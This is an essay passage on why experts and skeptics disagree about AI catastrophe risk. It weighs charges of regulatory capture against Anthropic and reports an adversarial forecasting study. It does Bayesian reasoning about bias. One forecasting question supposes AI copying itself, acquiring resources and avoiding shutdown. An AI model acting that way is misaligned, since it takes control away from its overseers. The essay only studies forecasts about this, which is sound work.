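In late November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a law for developers of the most advanced AI. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would protect big companies from smaller rivals. He argued that a company with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but businesses with many small custom models can't.

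Sacks had said much the same for over a year. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a strategy "based on fear-mongering". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) mentions a second charge, that the frightening scenarios are a marketing ploy. Warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound powerful.

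In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a more careful version of the charge. He thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his worry, since Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf adds that nobody can read Amodei's essays neutrally, because readers who already trust him see responsible leadership and the others see a huckster.

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he was working on the risks of AI by 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. If so, commercial interest can't have caused his original belief, but it could still affect which laws he favors or make him slow to notice evidence that the danger is smaller than he thought.

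VandeHei and Allen point out that most businesses have fought limits on competition, while these companies are asking for them. This doesn't answer Sacks, because regulatory capture is when a business gains from such limits. The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but that proves little either, because rules that keep out small rivals would help all four.

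Sacrifices are better evidence of a company's motives than statements. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and it recently delayed training its next model by six weeks. But a company might accept a short delay to win a favorable law.

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government for a way to slow AI down (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Many of them own shares that a real slowdown could make less valuable, although they too might gain from rules that hurt competitors. The best evidence comes from people who would gain from neither a slowdown nor such rules, or who gave something up to speak. Hinton left Google, Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Bengio's warnings cast doubt on his own life's work. Sacks's theory could give us reason to disregard Amodei's warning entirely and still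 not weaken theirs.

Ties to AI companies can also lead safety researchers to understate the dangers. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Karpf expects these evaluators either to depend on the company's backers for their pay or to hope for a job at the company. He has seen entry-level positions there advertised at around $400,000. An evaluator who wanted such a job would have a reason to play down the dangers.

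Sacks has interests too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) notes that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley technology circles, and raises the question of whether his accusation is hypocritical. Hypocrisy wouldn't make the accusation false, but people who discount Amodei's view of regulation because of his money should discount Sacks's for the same reason.

### Does it sound like religion or science fiction?

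Some people tell a story about AI in which a superior being is coming, most people can't see it, and the few who can must warn the rest. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) himself objects to thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. His own essay also draws on science fiction, opening with a scene from *Contact*, a film about aliens.

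Fears of AI catastrophe may resemble stories of the apocalypse, but that doesn't show that the stories caused the fears. Hopes that AI will cure most diseases and end poverty resemble heaven about as closely, so the comparison doesn't favor either side. It would be more convincing if worried people behaved like believers in a prophecy, for instance by treating the end as certain and never lowering their estimates. Some may, but the worried participants in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute did not.

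### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports an adversarial collaboration from April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed and what would change their minds. The participants were 11 skeptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group were safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the study and much AI safety work, had recommended some of them.

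The study followed a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave it 3%. Readers of the results offered two error theories to explain the gap. Some, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants hadn't had time to absorb the arguments. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. On either theory, the gap should shrink if the two sides talk for long enough.

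The participants debated online for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments well, but their forecasts had hardly changed.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
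|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year by which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

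An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously, not because of anything the skeptics had said.

Small changes like these may be normal when committed opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had tried it reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

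### What they still disagreed about

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how soon it would surpass humans at everything, how likely it was to develop goals that led it to kill people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that humans, a more intelligent species, had often wiped out other large mammals when they arrived in a new place.

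The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring them closer together. The best one was whether testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median skeptic put the chance of this at 1%, and the median concerned participant at 25%. But for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Learning whether AI could solve new mathematical problems would be expected to widen it slightly. AI has since disproved the Jacobian conjecture, but going by these forecasts, that shouldn't have brought the two sides closer together.

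Another forecast from the 2022 tournament gives some evidence that experts judged AI's progress better than superforecasters did. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This is only one question, though, and it concerns how fast AI improves, not whether people can control it.

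### How each side explained the other

One skeptic wrote that the concerned group spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity" and had a "bias towards catastrophe". When asked for the other side's best arguments, the same skeptic listed the charge that skeptics were "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates" (how often similar things have happened). So each group could accuse the other of a habit of thought that no amount of discussion would change.

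The two sides also distrusted each other's experts. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their forecasts would change if at least three of five leading safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk. The concerned participants would have become much less worried, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not have changed their forecasts. But both groups cared a great deal about whether their own peers would change their minds. That might be herding, although Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would see such a change as a sign of important new information.

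The study is evidence against the theories that the two sides disagree because one hadn't understood the other. It provides little evidence about theories based on money, careers or temperament, because 80 hours of discussion wouldn't remove those influences. It was also small, and its participants were chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show what experts in general believe.

### Do the explanations cancel out?

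An outsider who can't judge the arguments about AI may decide that both sides are biased and ignore them. Whether this is reasonable depends on how strong the two error theories are and how much each side's opinion was worth to begin with.

Suppose that, without bias, safety researchers would be ten times more likely to warn of serious danger if it were real than if it were not. Suppose skeptical researchers would likewise be ten times more likely to dismiss the danger if it were not real. Their opinions would cancel out. Now suppose there is a 50% chance, for each group, that it would have taken its position whatever the truth. By the formula used for the dieticians, the ratio for each group falls from 10 to about 1.8. The opinions still cancel out, so the outsider can rely only on the first-order arguments.

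If the two theories differ in strength, the opinions no longer cancel out. Suppose the chance is 20% for the safety researchers and still 50% for the skeptics. The safety researchers' warning now has a ratio of about 3.6, and together the two opinions favor real danger by about 2 to 1. An outsider who had put the chance of serious danger at 20% should raise it to 33%, so having the better error theory helps, but much less than either side might hope.

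Equally strong theories can also change the result when one side's opinion was worth more. If the skeptics' opinion has a ratio of 10 and the safety researchers' only 3, an outsider who began at 50% should put the chance of serious danger at 23%. If each group has a 50% chance of being biased in this way, the figure rises to 45%, because the skeptics' opinion loses more weight. Saying that everyone is biased therefore helps whichever side had less support. In 2015 that was probably the people who warned of catastrophe, but it will be the skeptics if most researchers come to share that alarm.

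Each side will probably think its own explanation of the other's error is stronger, since people see bias more easily in their opponents. The evidence so far doesn't clearly favor either explanation. Machine-learning researchers' attachment to their work and AI companies' interest in regulation are real influences that each push opinion in a clear direction, but neither explains the views of most people on the side it affects.

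The first-order arguments still have to be assessed. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk, sorts the disputed premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral judgments. An error theory can't settle a dispute about any of these premises.

### Should both sides lose confidence?

People who have already taken a side can't simply go back to the arguments, because the error theory is about how they read those arguments. A safety researcher who is 90% sure of serious danger might learn that there is an even chance her colleagues would have convinced her whether or not the arguments were good. Like the woman in Vavova's pet therapy experiment, she should then lower her confidence to 63%, using the same figures. The same reasoning should lower a skeptic's confidence that there is no serious danger from 90% to 63%. The two would still disagree, but much less than before.

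The same doubt can change a tiny estimate proportionally much more than a large one. Suppose a skeptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% concedes a 10% chance that the concerned group's estimate of 20% is right. The skeptic's estimate rises to 2.1%, almost 18 times what it was. If someone in the concerned group gives the skeptic's figure the same 10% chance of being right, their estimate falls only from 20% to 18%.

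The skeptic needs a better reason to concede as much as 10% than that someone else named a large number. Good evidence of having underestimated AI before would be one. The compromise also depends on the method of averaging. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, but the geometric average of the odds, which gives more weight to very small probabilities, gives 1.7%.

Even the lower figure would worry many of the skeptics. One said "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity will die the same way they would to a 25% chance.
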